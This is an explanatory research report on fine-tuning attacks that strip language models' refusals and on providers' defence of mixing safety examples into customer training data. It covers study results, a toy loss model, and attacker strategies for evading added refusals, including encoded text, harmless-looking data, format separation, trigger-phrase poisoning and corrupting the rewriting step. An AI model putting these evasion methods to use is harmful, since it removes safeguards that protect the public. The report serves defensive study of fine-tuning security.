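# Fine-tuning attacks designed to survive provider-injected safety data

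## How providers add safety examples to customer fine-tuning jobs

Several AI companies have offered fine-tuning services, in which a customer uploads examples and the company trains a model further on them. The customer can use the resulting model, but the company keeps its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A bank, for example, can upload a few hundred answered enquiries and get a model that replies in the bank's style. A hostile customer can use the same service to train away the model's unwillingness to help with weapons or malware. A provider can respond by adding safety data, which is training examples of safe behaviour, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, to whatever the customer uploads. This is called mixing. This report covers attacks by customers who expect mixing and design their data to get round it.

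### What fine-tuning changes

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and its weights determine those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts paired with desired answers and, as Google Cloud describes it for the Gemini models, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and those answers. A number called the loss measures this difference. Training computes the loss on a few examples, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats. Little data is needed: OpenAI requires at least ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*.

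Models do not reliably refuse harmful requests after their first training on huge collections of text. Developers teach them to refuse afterwards, partly by fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. A customer's fine-tuning job later changes the same weights, and the customer's own loss does not reward the model for continuing to refuse. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) applies the term "catastrophic forgetting", which means losing an earlier skill through later training, to refusals, which can weaken even when the customer's data is harmless.

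Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this forgetting in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field. They trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it to sort film reviews by sentiment. They varied the harmful share, the fraction of the customer's examples that show compliance with harmful requests. As the harmful share rose, the loss on the original refusal examples also rose, and the model gave harmful answers more often. Accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed, so a check of task performance would not have revealed the problem. In a related test, training on harmful examples also lowered the loss on unseen harmful examples, which means the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. Training on film reviews alone did little damage, though the team had chosen gentle training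 settings partly for that reason.

The best-known early result, from 2023, concerns GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models, at a cost of $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The models then complied with kinds of request that the examples had not covered. The researchers inferred that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails on harmful behaviour already present in the models, rather than adding new harmful behaviour. If that is right, the defender needs to preserve the model's existing safety behaviour through the customer's training, and mixing safety examples into the customer's data is the most direct way to try.

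### The combined loss and the mixing share

With mixing, training lowers two losses at once:

L(θ) = L_customer(θ) + λ · L_safety(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L_customer for the average loss on the customer's examples and L_safety for the average loss on the provider's safety examples. The factor λ sets how much the safety examples count. Some methods fix λ by hand. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses a sum of this form, but its safety term penalises drift from a reference model's word probabilities instead of using added examples.

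In plain mixing, the number of examples determines their weight. Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 examples and the provider adds 50 refusals. The mixing share is then 5% of the customer's data, or about 4.8% of the total (50 out of 1,050). The gap between the two figures widens quickly as the provider adds more refusals. Adding 1,000 would make the share 100% of the customer's data but 50% of the total. If every example counts equally, the 50 refusals carry one twentieth of the weight of the customer's data, so λ is 0.05, which equals the mixing share measured against the customer's data.

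Suppose that 100 of the customer's 1,000 examples show compliance with harmful requests, and the provider adds 50 refusals. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that in such a run, weight changes that lower the loss on the customer's examples can raise the loss on the safety examples, and vice versa. It also reports that this conflict destabilises training and that harmful prompts in the customer's data make it worse.

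Adding more refusals has limits as a defense. To keep safety data at a fixed share of the training mix, a provider must add it in proportion to each customer's upload, and Huang and colleagues point out that the compute required grows accordingly. Too much safety data can also make models refuse harmless questions, as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* found. The choice of examples matters too. *DataRx* (2026), a study of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, found that safety examples drawn at random from public datasets gave highly inconsistent protection.

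### Who controls what

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and can see. In Huang and colleagues' version, the attacker chooses the training data and later sends requests to the finished model. The provider controls the rest of the process and can filter the upload, add examples, choose the training method and decide how to serve the model. The provider has to keep the model safe while letting it learn the customer's task about as well as it would without the defence. The attacker has no copy of the weights and normally cannot see the added examples or tell how many there are.

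The survey assumes that customers have no control over training settings, but real services allow some choice. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes options for the number of passes over the data, the size of each training step and how much of the model's behaviour the job can change. Any defence that works only under the provider's preferred settings can therefore fail when a customer chooses different ones.

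The survey distinguishes deliberate attackers from customers who upload harmful material without noticing, and suggests that the accidental case is more common. It describes the deliberate attacker as trying to get harmful answers from the provider's own servers to cause the provider legal trouble. This is an odd motive to assume, since an attacker could simply want the harmful answers. For mixing, the important distinction is whether the customer reacts to the defence. A careless customer doesn't, while an adaptive attacker knows or guesses that the provider adds refusals and designs the data accordingly. Such an attacker can use more harmful examples, encoded text, harmless-looking data, or training that confines refusals to the format of the provider's examples.

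### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that the fine-tuned model answers harmfully. An experimenter gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and a judge marks whether each answer is harmful. If the judge marks 60 of 200 answers as harmful, the rate is 30%.

The judge is usually software, though it may be a person. Among fine-tuning studies, Huang and colleagues found some that count the answers flagged by a moderation model, others that have GPT-4 grade answers on a five-point scale, and one that searches the answer for set strings of text. These methods measure different things. A keyword judge typically looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every other answer as a success, even if it is garbled or useless. A model judge with detailed instructions can assess whether the answer would help someone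 do harm.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Attacks that put the request in a rarely used language succeeded 96.0% of the time on average according to keyword matching, but 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model acting as judge. The number of attempts also affects the success rate. With 100 responses sampled for each unaltered request, the rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the Qwen3 judge.

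Test sets can also distort results. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested models on the requests from one widely used collection without applying any attack. Older models answered a considerable number of them and newer models still answered some, possibly because current safety policies no longer forbid everything on the list. If a fine-tuned model answers 10% of the requests on such a list, that may include some it would have answered before anyone tampered with it.

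Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. They give the example of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample would not make that comparison valid. They wrote about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying, and left out fine-tuning attacks because those need a different setup. The rule still applies to fine-tuning studies because they use the same kinds of judges and test lists. If one paper reports that mixing in safety examples cut the success rate from 80% to 10% and another reports a cut from 50% to 20%, we can't conclude that the first defence is better. The informative comparison is between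 results before and after the change under study, within a single experiment that uses the same requests and the same judge.

### Mixing in commercial services

Nova Forge, a service for customising Amazon's Nova models, is the clearest public case of a provider mixing its own data into customers' training runs. Amazon sells it through its cloud business, AWS. In the launch post, *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, AWS presents this mixing as a remedy for forgetting that helps to preserve general skills and "safety benefits".

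AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) summarises a test in which Nova 2 Lite, trained on customer data alone, fell from 0.75 to 0.47 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. When Amazon's data made up 25% of the total, the score held at 0.74, but the improvement on the customer's own task shrank from 17 points to 12. This is good evidence that mixing can prevent a model from forgetting general knowledge, but the scores do not measure whether it still refuses harmful requests.

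Amazon lets customers control how much safety data is added to their fine-tuning jobs. According to AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Amazon's data is mixed in only if the customer adds a block of settings to the job. The customer sets the percentage of the total that comes from its own data and divides the rest among Amazon's categories, one of which is "rai", for responsible AI. AWS describes this category as scenarios about ethical principles and safety but doesn't state how many are refusals. In the sample settings for Nova 1.0 text models, half the total is Amazon's data, and 1% of that half is responsible AI, or 0.5% of the total. If the percentages count examples, a customer with 1,000 of its own would get about ten from the responsible-AI category, a mixing share of 1% of the customer's data. The sample for Nova 2.0 models that also handle images and video has no responsible-AI category.

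Customers can also leave out Amazon's data entirely, because Amazon's software toolkit lets them set their own data's share anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, according to its documentation, AWS's *Nova Data Mixing*. In the documentation's example, Amazon's share consists of code and mathematics. AWS recommends that customers who care only about performance on their own task train the finished Nova model without mixing. It also suggests that customers with approval to adjust content moderation change the responsible-AI percentage to match their requirements.

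Optional data mixing works for customers whose interests match the provider's. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge notes wants to keep the model's refusals, and adding some responsible-AI data may stop them from eroding unnoticed. An attacker wants to remove the refusals and can simply choose 100% customer data or mix in only mathematics data. Mixing can work against attackers only if the provider requires it on every job and doesn't let the customer set the amount.

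Nova Forge uses other safeguards besides data mixing. AWS refers to a "robust adaptation method" that limits changes to the base model's protections, but does not disclose how it works or whether it involves extra data. AWS leaves final safety testing to the customer. For models deployed on Amazon's hosting service, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* provides for automated classifiers that look for harmful content.

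Other providers disclose less about what goes into training. Anthropic said in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that its "fine-tuning technique" preserved the model family's low risk of harmful outputs, but did not describe the technique. OpenAI, which has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes screening the training data before fine-tuning and testing the model afterwards. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's mentions added safety data, and Google Cloud's instructions for creating a tuning job include no step for it. An outside review, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), recorded only that "safety mitigations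 are in place" at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

These documents do not show whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft or Google mixes safety data into customers' fine-tuning jobs. They may still do so, since a provider that did it covertly would have good reason not to disclose it. Outside researchers therefore build their own versions of the defence, usually without the developer's original safety data. *GR-SAP* (2026) addresses this by having the model generate a substitute set from its own responses.

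## The view that well-matched safety data holds up under attack

The optimistic view of mixing in safety data is that a provider can preserve a model's refusals, even when the customer wants to remove them, if it chooses that data well. Choosing well mostly means writing the safety examples in the same format as the customer's data.

Much of the appeal of mixing in safety data is that the provider can treat every job alike, without deciding which customers are hostile. Screening uploads requires the provider to recognise harmful ones, which a hostile customer will try to disguise. Mixing is also inexpensive, since a few hundred short examples can make a big difference and researchers have published large collections of them. As *DataRx* points out, mixing doesn't add to the cost of running the finished model, whereas a separate moderation system does. The provider also sees the customer's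 data before choosing the safety data.

### Early tests with generic refusals

The idea of protecting a model with a small amount of safety data goes back to 2023. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model that had no safety training. They trained it to follow instructions using 20,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training after adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples, or 0.5% to 10% of the ordinary data. The safety examples were cheap to make. They took 2,000 hostile questions from a public collection, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies (mostly refusals), turned the questions into instructions and reviewed the results by hand.

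Without safety examples, the model responded unsafely to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions for which the team read its answers. Adding 100 safety examples lowered the average harmfulness of its answers, as scored by a classifier trained on human ratings. Adding 500 to 1,000, equal to 2.5% to 5% of the ordinary data, lowered it substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. The main drawback was over-refusal. With 2,000 safety examples, the model refused more than half of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

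This is encouraging for mixing, but it doesn't test mixing as a defence. LLaMA had no refusal behaviour for fine-tuning to remove, and none of the 20,000 ordinary examples was included to teach compliance with harmful requests, so the ordinary data and the safety data conflicted little. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately didn't test adversarial attacks, and they expected experts to find ways around their models' refusals.

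In a side experiment that mattered a good deal for later work, they trained some models on the hostile questions in their original form instead of rephrasing them as instructions. Those models obeyed harmful instructions more often than models whose safety examples covered the same subjects but were written as instructions. Refusals learned in one form carried over only partly to another. A half-and-half mixture of questions and instructions avoided most of the problem.

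In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) then tested the same safety examples against a deliberate attack. In this study they also overrode GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples. For the mixing tests, the team uploaded harmful examples and refusals together through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, supplying both the customer's data and the provider's. GPT-4 graded the answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The reported rate counts only answers with the worst grade, so it is stricter than an attack success rate that counts every harmful answer.

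With 100 harmful examples and no refusals, the rate was 91.8%. It fell to 72.1% with 10 refusals added, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. A second attack used ten examples with no explicitly toxic content to train the model to put obedience first. Its rate was 87.3% with no refusals, 43.3% with three, 40.0% with five and 13.0% with ten. A third test, on ordinary data, also showed some improvement.

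Supporters of mixing see the second attack as stronger evidence for their view. Neither the moderation tools the team tried nor GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged any of the ten examples. Adding ten refusals still removed most of the damage, without anyone having to detect a problem with the upload.

Generic refusals did not fully restore the model's safety. The best result against each attack needed as many refusals as the customer had examples, so refusals made up 50% of the combined data. Against the 100 harmful examples, doubling the refusals from 50 to 100 lowered the rate of harmful answers by only 3.4 points, to 23.0%, compared with 1.8% before any customer fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues expected some gap, because OpenAI had made the model safe with reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgements of its answers), whereas mixing only trains the model to imitate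 sample refusals. They still suggested that companies with closed models could make mixing mandatory.

### Rewriting refusals to match the customer's data

Both of these studies used generic safety data, meaning refusals whose form does not depend on what the customer uploads. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2025) argued in *Do as I do (Safely)* that the form of these refusals determines whether the defence works. They presented an earlier version, *Mimicking User Data*, at a 2024 workshop.

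The researchers studied task-specific fine-tuning, in which each training example has a clear right answer, as a multiple-choice question does. They prepared ordinary and adversarial versions of seven such datasets. The adversarial versions kept the harmless subject matter but changed how the examples were presented to the model, so that training also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. A reviewer would see little to object to in such a dataset, and the finished model would still do the task reasonably well. The researchers found that customers who presented their data in the ordinary way were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident, but that an attacker could turn almost any of the datasets into an effective attack.

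They then compared three kinds of safety data, including generic examples and examples that a language model had rewritten to match the customer's task format and prompting style. If a customer uploads multiple-choice questions, for instance, the matched safety examples are also formatted as multiple-choice questions, but they contain harmful requests that the model learns to refuse.

The combined loss helps explain why matching should matter. A model can lower both parts of the loss by learning to refuse harmful requests in any format, or by learning to refuse requests that look like the provider's examples and comply with requests that look like the customer's. If the two sets of data look different, training doesn't penalise the second solution, because no example pairs the customer's format with a refusal. An attacker can then put later requests in the format that the model complies with.

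Matched safety data keeps the model from relying on format to decide when to refuse. When harmful requests and ordinary task questions share a format, the model can lower the safety loss only by attending to the content of the request. The weaker protection that Bianchi and colleagues got from safety data phrased as questions is a mild case of the same reliance on format.

Matching is also why mixing might hold up against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who guesses roughly what generic refusals look like can design data that looks different. But matched refusals are based on the customer's data, so if the attacker switches to a stranger format, the rewriting model copies that format, and nobody at the company has to work out why the customer chose it.

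Eiras and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with a 10% share of safety data, which is about the same amount whether measured against the customer's data or the total. In the worst case, the attack success rate was 55.96% with no mixing, 23.85% with generic safety data, and 0% with matched safety data. The models' performance on the customer's task stayed about the same.

Matching also reduced how much safety data the provider needed. Mixing in 1% matched data often protected the model better than mixing in 50% generic data, which takes at least fifty times as many safety examples. A provider that can stay near 1% largely avoids the extra computation and over-refusal that come with larger shares.

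In another test, on data that mixed formats, adding generic safety data raised the attack success rate from 7.50% to 27.88%. One possible explanation is that the refusal examples shared a uniform style of their own, which made it easier for the model to learn where refusals belong, and so where they don't. Whatever the cause, a provider can't assume that adding generic refusals is harmless.

### Later tests of matching and selection

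*DataRx* offers an independent check on newer models, though without an attacker. The study fine-tuned three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 on seven ordinary tasks, with safety data equal to 1% of the customer's data. The safety examples came from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. The study compared randomly drawn examples with examples that Llama 2 13B had rewritten in the manner of Eiras and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the seven tasks and three lists of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

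| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, matched | Aegis, random | Aegis, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.24 | 59.23 | 20.46 | 7.50 | 6.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.06 | 50.08 | 17.69 | 13.77 | 9.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.75 | 88.31 | 72.59 | 37.77 | 30.14 |

Matched data did better than random data in all six comparisons, which supports the central claim. But the choice of collection mattered more than matching. Random examples from BeaverTails left all three models less safe than no safety data at all, which *DataRx* attributes to noisy examples in the collection. Rewriting the examples into the right format, which doesn't correct bad ones, repaired most of that damage but did little more. Llama 3 ended up almost exactly as safe as it would have been with no safety data.

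The benefit also varied by task. Adding matched Aegis data cut Mistral's attack success rate from 90.27% to 15.73% when the model was trained on grade-school mathematics. With code generation, the rate rose slightly, from 81.92% to 83.33%. This may be because a harmful request is harder to recast as a convincing programming exercise than as a quiz question, but the study did not test that explanation.

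*DataRx* contradicts Eiras and colleagues on whether ordinary customers' harmless data erodes safety. It did so in all three models when training used larger weight updates, which usually improved task performance. The study suggests that the earlier work used models with stronger safeguards and gentler training. If so, some of the success of matched data in the original experiments may also have depended on those conditions.

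*DataRx* mainly proposes selecting safety examples according to what the model has not yet learned to refuse. For each harmful request in a collection, the method uses the model's internal activations to measure how closely the model's own answer and the recommended refusal each resemble a refusal. It keeps the examples with the widest gap between the two, on the reasoning that a model learns little from refusals it already gives. With Aegis, this brought the average rates down to 4.31% for Llama 3, 4.64% for Qwen and 29.96% for Mistral. With BeaverTails, where matching had worked poorly, the rates were 13.70%, 12.29% and 62.43%. A provider might reasonably want to combine selection with rewriting, since selection addresses the quality of the examples and rewriting addresses their format.

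Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reached a similar view of selection while studying a different problem. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The team fine-tuned small open-weight models on four datasets known to cause it and compared several defences that a fine-tuning service could realistically use. One added good examples to the training data, another penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and others pushed the model towards the bad trait during training so that training would be less likely to build it into the weights.

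To choose the examples, they first made some misaligned models of their own and scored each candidate example by

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L_misaligned is the average loss of the misaligned models on the example's answer, L_aligned is the loss of the original model, and ε is a small constant that stops unusually low losses from distorting the ranking. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to a well-behaved model and unnaturally to a misaligned one. None of the misaligned models had trained on the customer's dataset, so a provider could do the scoring in advance, without knowing what a given customer would upload.

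Selected examples gave the best overall results of any method compared. Randomly chosen examples were only moderately effective and made the models' answers less coherent. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which also led to incoherent answers to general questions, so the team filtered them out. The study's most successful added data therefore consisted of good answers to harmless questions.

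This is good evidence that well-chosen data can counteract harmful training. But Kaczér and colleagues wanted to stop bad behaviour from spreading, and they rated a method higher if the model could still learn the narrow behaviour in the customer's data. A customer who only wants a model to write insecure code would still get one that does.

### How few examples can restore refusals

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extreme claim about how little safety data is needed. Its method is closely related to mixing, but the safety training comes after the customer's fine-tuning, in a short extra round that uses a single harmful request paired with a refusal. The researchers chose this example from 256 candidates by searching for the one that best restored the original model's refusals without disturbing what the model had learned from the customer.

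Training on 100 harmful examples had raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5% to 95.5%. The single refusal then lowered it to 0%. The classifier from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, judged the responses. Mistral 7B went from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen 2.5 7B from 98.8% to 10.0%, both slightly below the original models' rates. On GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, the team used ten examples, the fine-tuning service's minimum. Training on a harmless database task had raised its rate to 12.4%, and the ten examples returned it to 0%.

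Zhang and colleagues explain this through the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights. They found that the gradients of safety examples lie mostly along a few shared directions, nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples. One refusal therefore pushes against nearly the same change that a hundred harmful examples made.

The result shows how little safety data may be needed, but it doesn't transfer directly to mixing. In a mixed run, the customer's examples counteract the safety data until training ends, whereas the extra round trains only on the refusal. The same study tested Lisa, a method that adds safety data during fine-tuning itself. On Llama 2 7B, after the same database task, Lisa lowered the attack success rate only from 15.4% to 12.0%, while training on the single refusal afterwards lowered it to 0%.

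### The rewriting step as a target

Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the rewriting step of their defence, but they did not test such an attack.

Matching is effective because a language model imitates the customer's upload when it rewrites the safety data, but this also gives the customer an influence over the refusals that generic safety data doesn't allow. An attacker who knows this has a reason to upload data that the rewriting model handles badly, for example by losing the harmful request or the refusal. In the BeaverTails results, poor safety examples left models less safe than none, which suggests that such an attack could make the added data harmful. The adversarial datasets behind the 0% result on GPT-3.5 were designed to weaken the model's refusals, and none were designed to corrupt the safety examples that the provider would add.

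## The view that an attacker who adapts can get round any added data

An attack on the rewriting step would exploit a weakness in one version of the defence that a provider might be able to repair. A more pessimistic view is that a customer who plans for mixing can get round any data the provider adds. The provider's refusals constrain the model only on inputs that it treats as similar to them. The attacker chooses the rest of the training data and, later, the requests, and can try to choose both so that the model doesn't treat them as similar to the refusals. A large model is also flexible enough to learn the customer's examples and the provider's at once.

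### How far a refusal reaches

Training on one example also changes a model's answers to other inputs. For a small training step on an input x, *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an approximation for the change in the model's output f on a different input x′:

change in f(x′) ≈ −η · (∂L/∂f) · ⟨∂f(x′)/∂θ, ∂f(x)/∂θ⟩

Here η is the size of the step, ∂L/∂f is the rate at which the loss on x changes with the model's output, and θ is the weights. The term in angle brackets compares how the outputs for x and x′ depend on the weights. If it is large, a step that changes the answer to x also changes the answer to x′, but if it is close to zero, the answer to x′ barely changes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to fine-tuning language models, and also includes a term for how similar the model's gradients are for two inputs.

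This similarity is specific to the model, so requests that look alike to a human reader may be far apart by this measure, or vice versa. A provider therefore can't tell which other requests its refusals will affect just by reading them.

A refusal added to the fine-tuning data can affect how a model responds to prompts quite different from the one refused. In *Safety at One Shot*, a single refusal restored Llama 3.1 8B's safeguards, which could not have happened if each refusal affected only responses to similar prompts. But the argument that an attacker can get round any added data requires only that the refusals leave some kind of prompt unaffected.

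### A toy case

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model can only comply with a harmful request or refuse it, and has no tendency from earlier training toward either. It trains on h examples of compliance from the customer and s refusals from the provider, and every example counts equally.

If the model cannot tell the customer's prompts from the provider's, it must use one probability of compliance, p, for all of them. The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, so the total is

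L(p) = −h ln p − s ln(1 − p)

The slope of this function is −h/p + s/(1 − p). Setting the slope to zero gives h(1 − p) = sp, and therefore

p = h/(h + s)

The loss is lowest at this value, since it rises on either side. With 100 examples of compliance and 50 refusals, the model complies 66.7% of the time. Doubling the refusals to 100 lowers the rate to 50%, and reaching 1% takes 9,900 refusals.

Now suppose that the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. It can use one probability of compliance for the customer's prompts, p_c, and another for the provider's, p_s:

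L(p_c, p_s) = −h ln p_c − s ln(1 − p_s)

Each probability appears in only one term, so training can minimise the two terms separately. The customer's loss falls towards zero as p_c approaches 1, and the safety loss falls towards zero as p_s approaches 0. The model with the lowest total loss complies with every request that resembles the customer's and refuses every request that resembles the provider's. This solution is the same whether the provider adds 50 refusals or 50,000.

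The model that separates the prompts also has the lower loss. With 100 examples of compliance and 50 refusals, a model that gives every prompt the same probability of refusal can't get its total loss below about 95.5, of which the refusals contribute 54.9, while a model that separates the prompts can bring both parts to zero. A provider that watched only the safety loss would see it fall to zero even though the result was the model the attacker wanted.

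Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, proved a more general result. They analysed the combined loss, with a weight λ on the safety examples, and asked how much worse the finished model fits the customer's data than the best possible model would. They showed that this gap, G, obeys

G ≤ λ · Σ D(x) · KL(x)

The sum runs over the prompts x that appear in both datasets. D(x) is the frequency of x in the safety data, and KL(x) measures how much the provider's desired answers to x differ from the customer's. If the datasets share no prompts, the sum is empty and the gap is zero, however large λ is.

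Chen and colleagues had honest customers in mind. For them, the result means that safety data doesn't interfere with learning a task it doesn't overlap with. In experiments on Llama 2 7B, they used general instructions in place of safety data, and the model fitted a customer dataset of code changes better than one of general instructions similar to those they had added. But the proof doesn't depend on the customer's data being harmless, so the bound should hold for an attacker too.

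The theorem is only a limited guide to real models. It considers only prompts that match exactly, and two sets of requests written by different people may share none. It also assumes that the model can fit both datasets perfectly. A real model generalises between similar prompts, and the theorem does not establish how similar they must be before refusals in one dataset interfere with compliance in the other.

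### Four strategies for the attacker

An attacker's simplest response to added refusals is to raise h. If the provider scales its refusals with the upload, a bigger upload doesn't help, because only the proportions matter. The formula becomes q/(q + m), where q is the harmful share and m is the mixing share, both measured against the customer's data. With a mixing share of 5%, raising the harmful share from 10% to 50% raises compliance from 66.7% to 90.9%, but it also makes the upload easier for the provider to spot.

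An attacker who expects screening can use encoded text. A model that has learned to read a cipher may treat a request in that cipher as quite different from the same request in plain English. If so, training it on plain-English refusals hardly affects its answers to encoded requests, and adding more such refusals won't help.

With harmless-looking data, h appears to be zero, and the formula predicts no compliance. The attack can work only if examples that a reviewer would pass still move the model towards complying. The similarity formula allows this because an example's effect depends on gradients, not on whether its text mentions anything harmful. If each of 1,000 such examples had one twentieth of the effect of an explicit one, together they would have the effect of 50 explicit ones.

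The remaining strategy is to make the customer's prompts look clearly different from the provider's, so that the model learns to refuse only when a prompt has the format of the safety data. A safety test of ordinary requests could miss this, because those requests may look more like the provider's examples than the customer's.

### Whether training finds such a model

The toy case shows that a model can fit the provider's refusal examples and still serve the attacker, but not that training will produce such a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, come closest to measuring whether it will. They studied poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into a dataset that someone else will train on. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a particular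 phrase.

The data contained one refusal for every harmful answer, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of prompt apart would have complied about half the time. Given enough examples, the models learned both behaviours. Llama mostly went on refusing when the phrase was absent, even if the request contained a similar one. A GPT-4o judge classified the answers as compliant or not.

In the same experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of harmful examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This suggests that diluting harmful examples with ordinary data is a weak defence, but it doesn't show that extra refusals are useless, because Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of refusals and harmful answers. They also wrote both sets, whereas a customer has to separate its data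 from refusals it has never seen.

Models can also learn this kind of split without anyone planning it. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice, after which 19.75% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding ordinary good answers equal to 5% of the customer's data cut this to 4.42%, and choosing those answers carefully cut it to 1.48%. On medical questions, however, the rate stayed at about 52% throughout, so the added data corrected the model's general behaviour but not its behaviour on the customer's subject. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Conditional misalignment*, where ordinary training produced models that misbehaved only when prompts resembled the harmful data. These results are only indirect evidence about how added refusals would fare.

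The toy case also ignores what the model learned before the customer fine-tuned it. Qi and colleagues' 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest that this matters a great deal. For 100 harmful examples with 10, 50 and 100 refusals, the toy formula gives compliance rates of 91%, 67% and 50%, but they measured 72.1%, 26.4% and 23.0%. To get 26.4% from the formula, the provider would need about 280 refusals instead of 50. Their strict scoring may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because with no refusals they measured 91.8%, not far below the formula's 100%. A model that has already learned to refuse probably needs fewer added refusals than one that hasn't.

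Earlier training can help the attacker too. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models trained further tend to keep what they learned in pretraining and lose the safety training that came later. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The toy case therefore can't predict the success rate of a real attack, and could overestimate or underestimate it.

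### Secrecy, variety and matched formats

Defenders can reply that even if a model that evades the added data exists, the attacker still has to find it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that the attacker sees only the finished model's output. Such an attacker can learn by trial and error, but a failed job gives little indication of which refusals caused the failure. Each attempt also costs money, though early attacks needed very little, and gives the provider another chance to notice a suspicious upload.

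Secrecy can also let the provider use separable contexts. Huang and colleagues describe a defence called BEA, in which the provider attaches a hidden prompt to its refusals during training and later places the same prompt before every request to the trained model. The attacker does not control this prompt, so every request arrives in a context where the model has learned to refuse. If the request also contains a feature that the customer's data has tied to compliance, the model receives two conflicting signals, and the toy case does not show which will prevail.

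Variety makes it harder to find a kind of prompt that the refusals don't cover. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) offers some indirect support for this. It found that safeguards were more fragile when a customer's data resembled the data from the model's original safety training, even if the customer's data was harmless. One proposed remedy, according to Huang and colleagues, is to make the original safety data more diverse, so that customers' datasets are less similar to it. This is compatible with the case for matched refusals, which resemble the customer's data on purpose, because the timing is different. Later training can overwrite refusals that the model learned earlier, whereas mixing trains the model on the refusals and the customer's data together.

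Matched formats are the defenders' best answer to the toy case, because they remove the easiest way to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If the model can find no other difference, compliance is again h/(h + s) and every added refusal helps. But the prompts must be hard for the model to tell apart, not just for a human reader. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* supports this with experiments on Qwen 2.5 models of two sizes. The study identified a region of the models' internal activations that predicted whether added harmless data would stop narrow bad behaviour from spreading. Rewriting the data to fall within that region made it much more effective. However, the study did not include an attacker trying to defeat the defence.

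To get round all of these measures, an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the model can distinguish and the provider has not covered. Matching the safety data to the attacker's format helps only if the rewriting model can produce sound refusals in whatever format the attacker picks.

### Why defences need adaptive tests

The effectiveness of these obstacles depends on how the attacker responds to them, and security researchers have long seen defences fail once someone tried to break them. They usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A system may still rely on a secret key, but it should stay secure even if the attacker learns its design.

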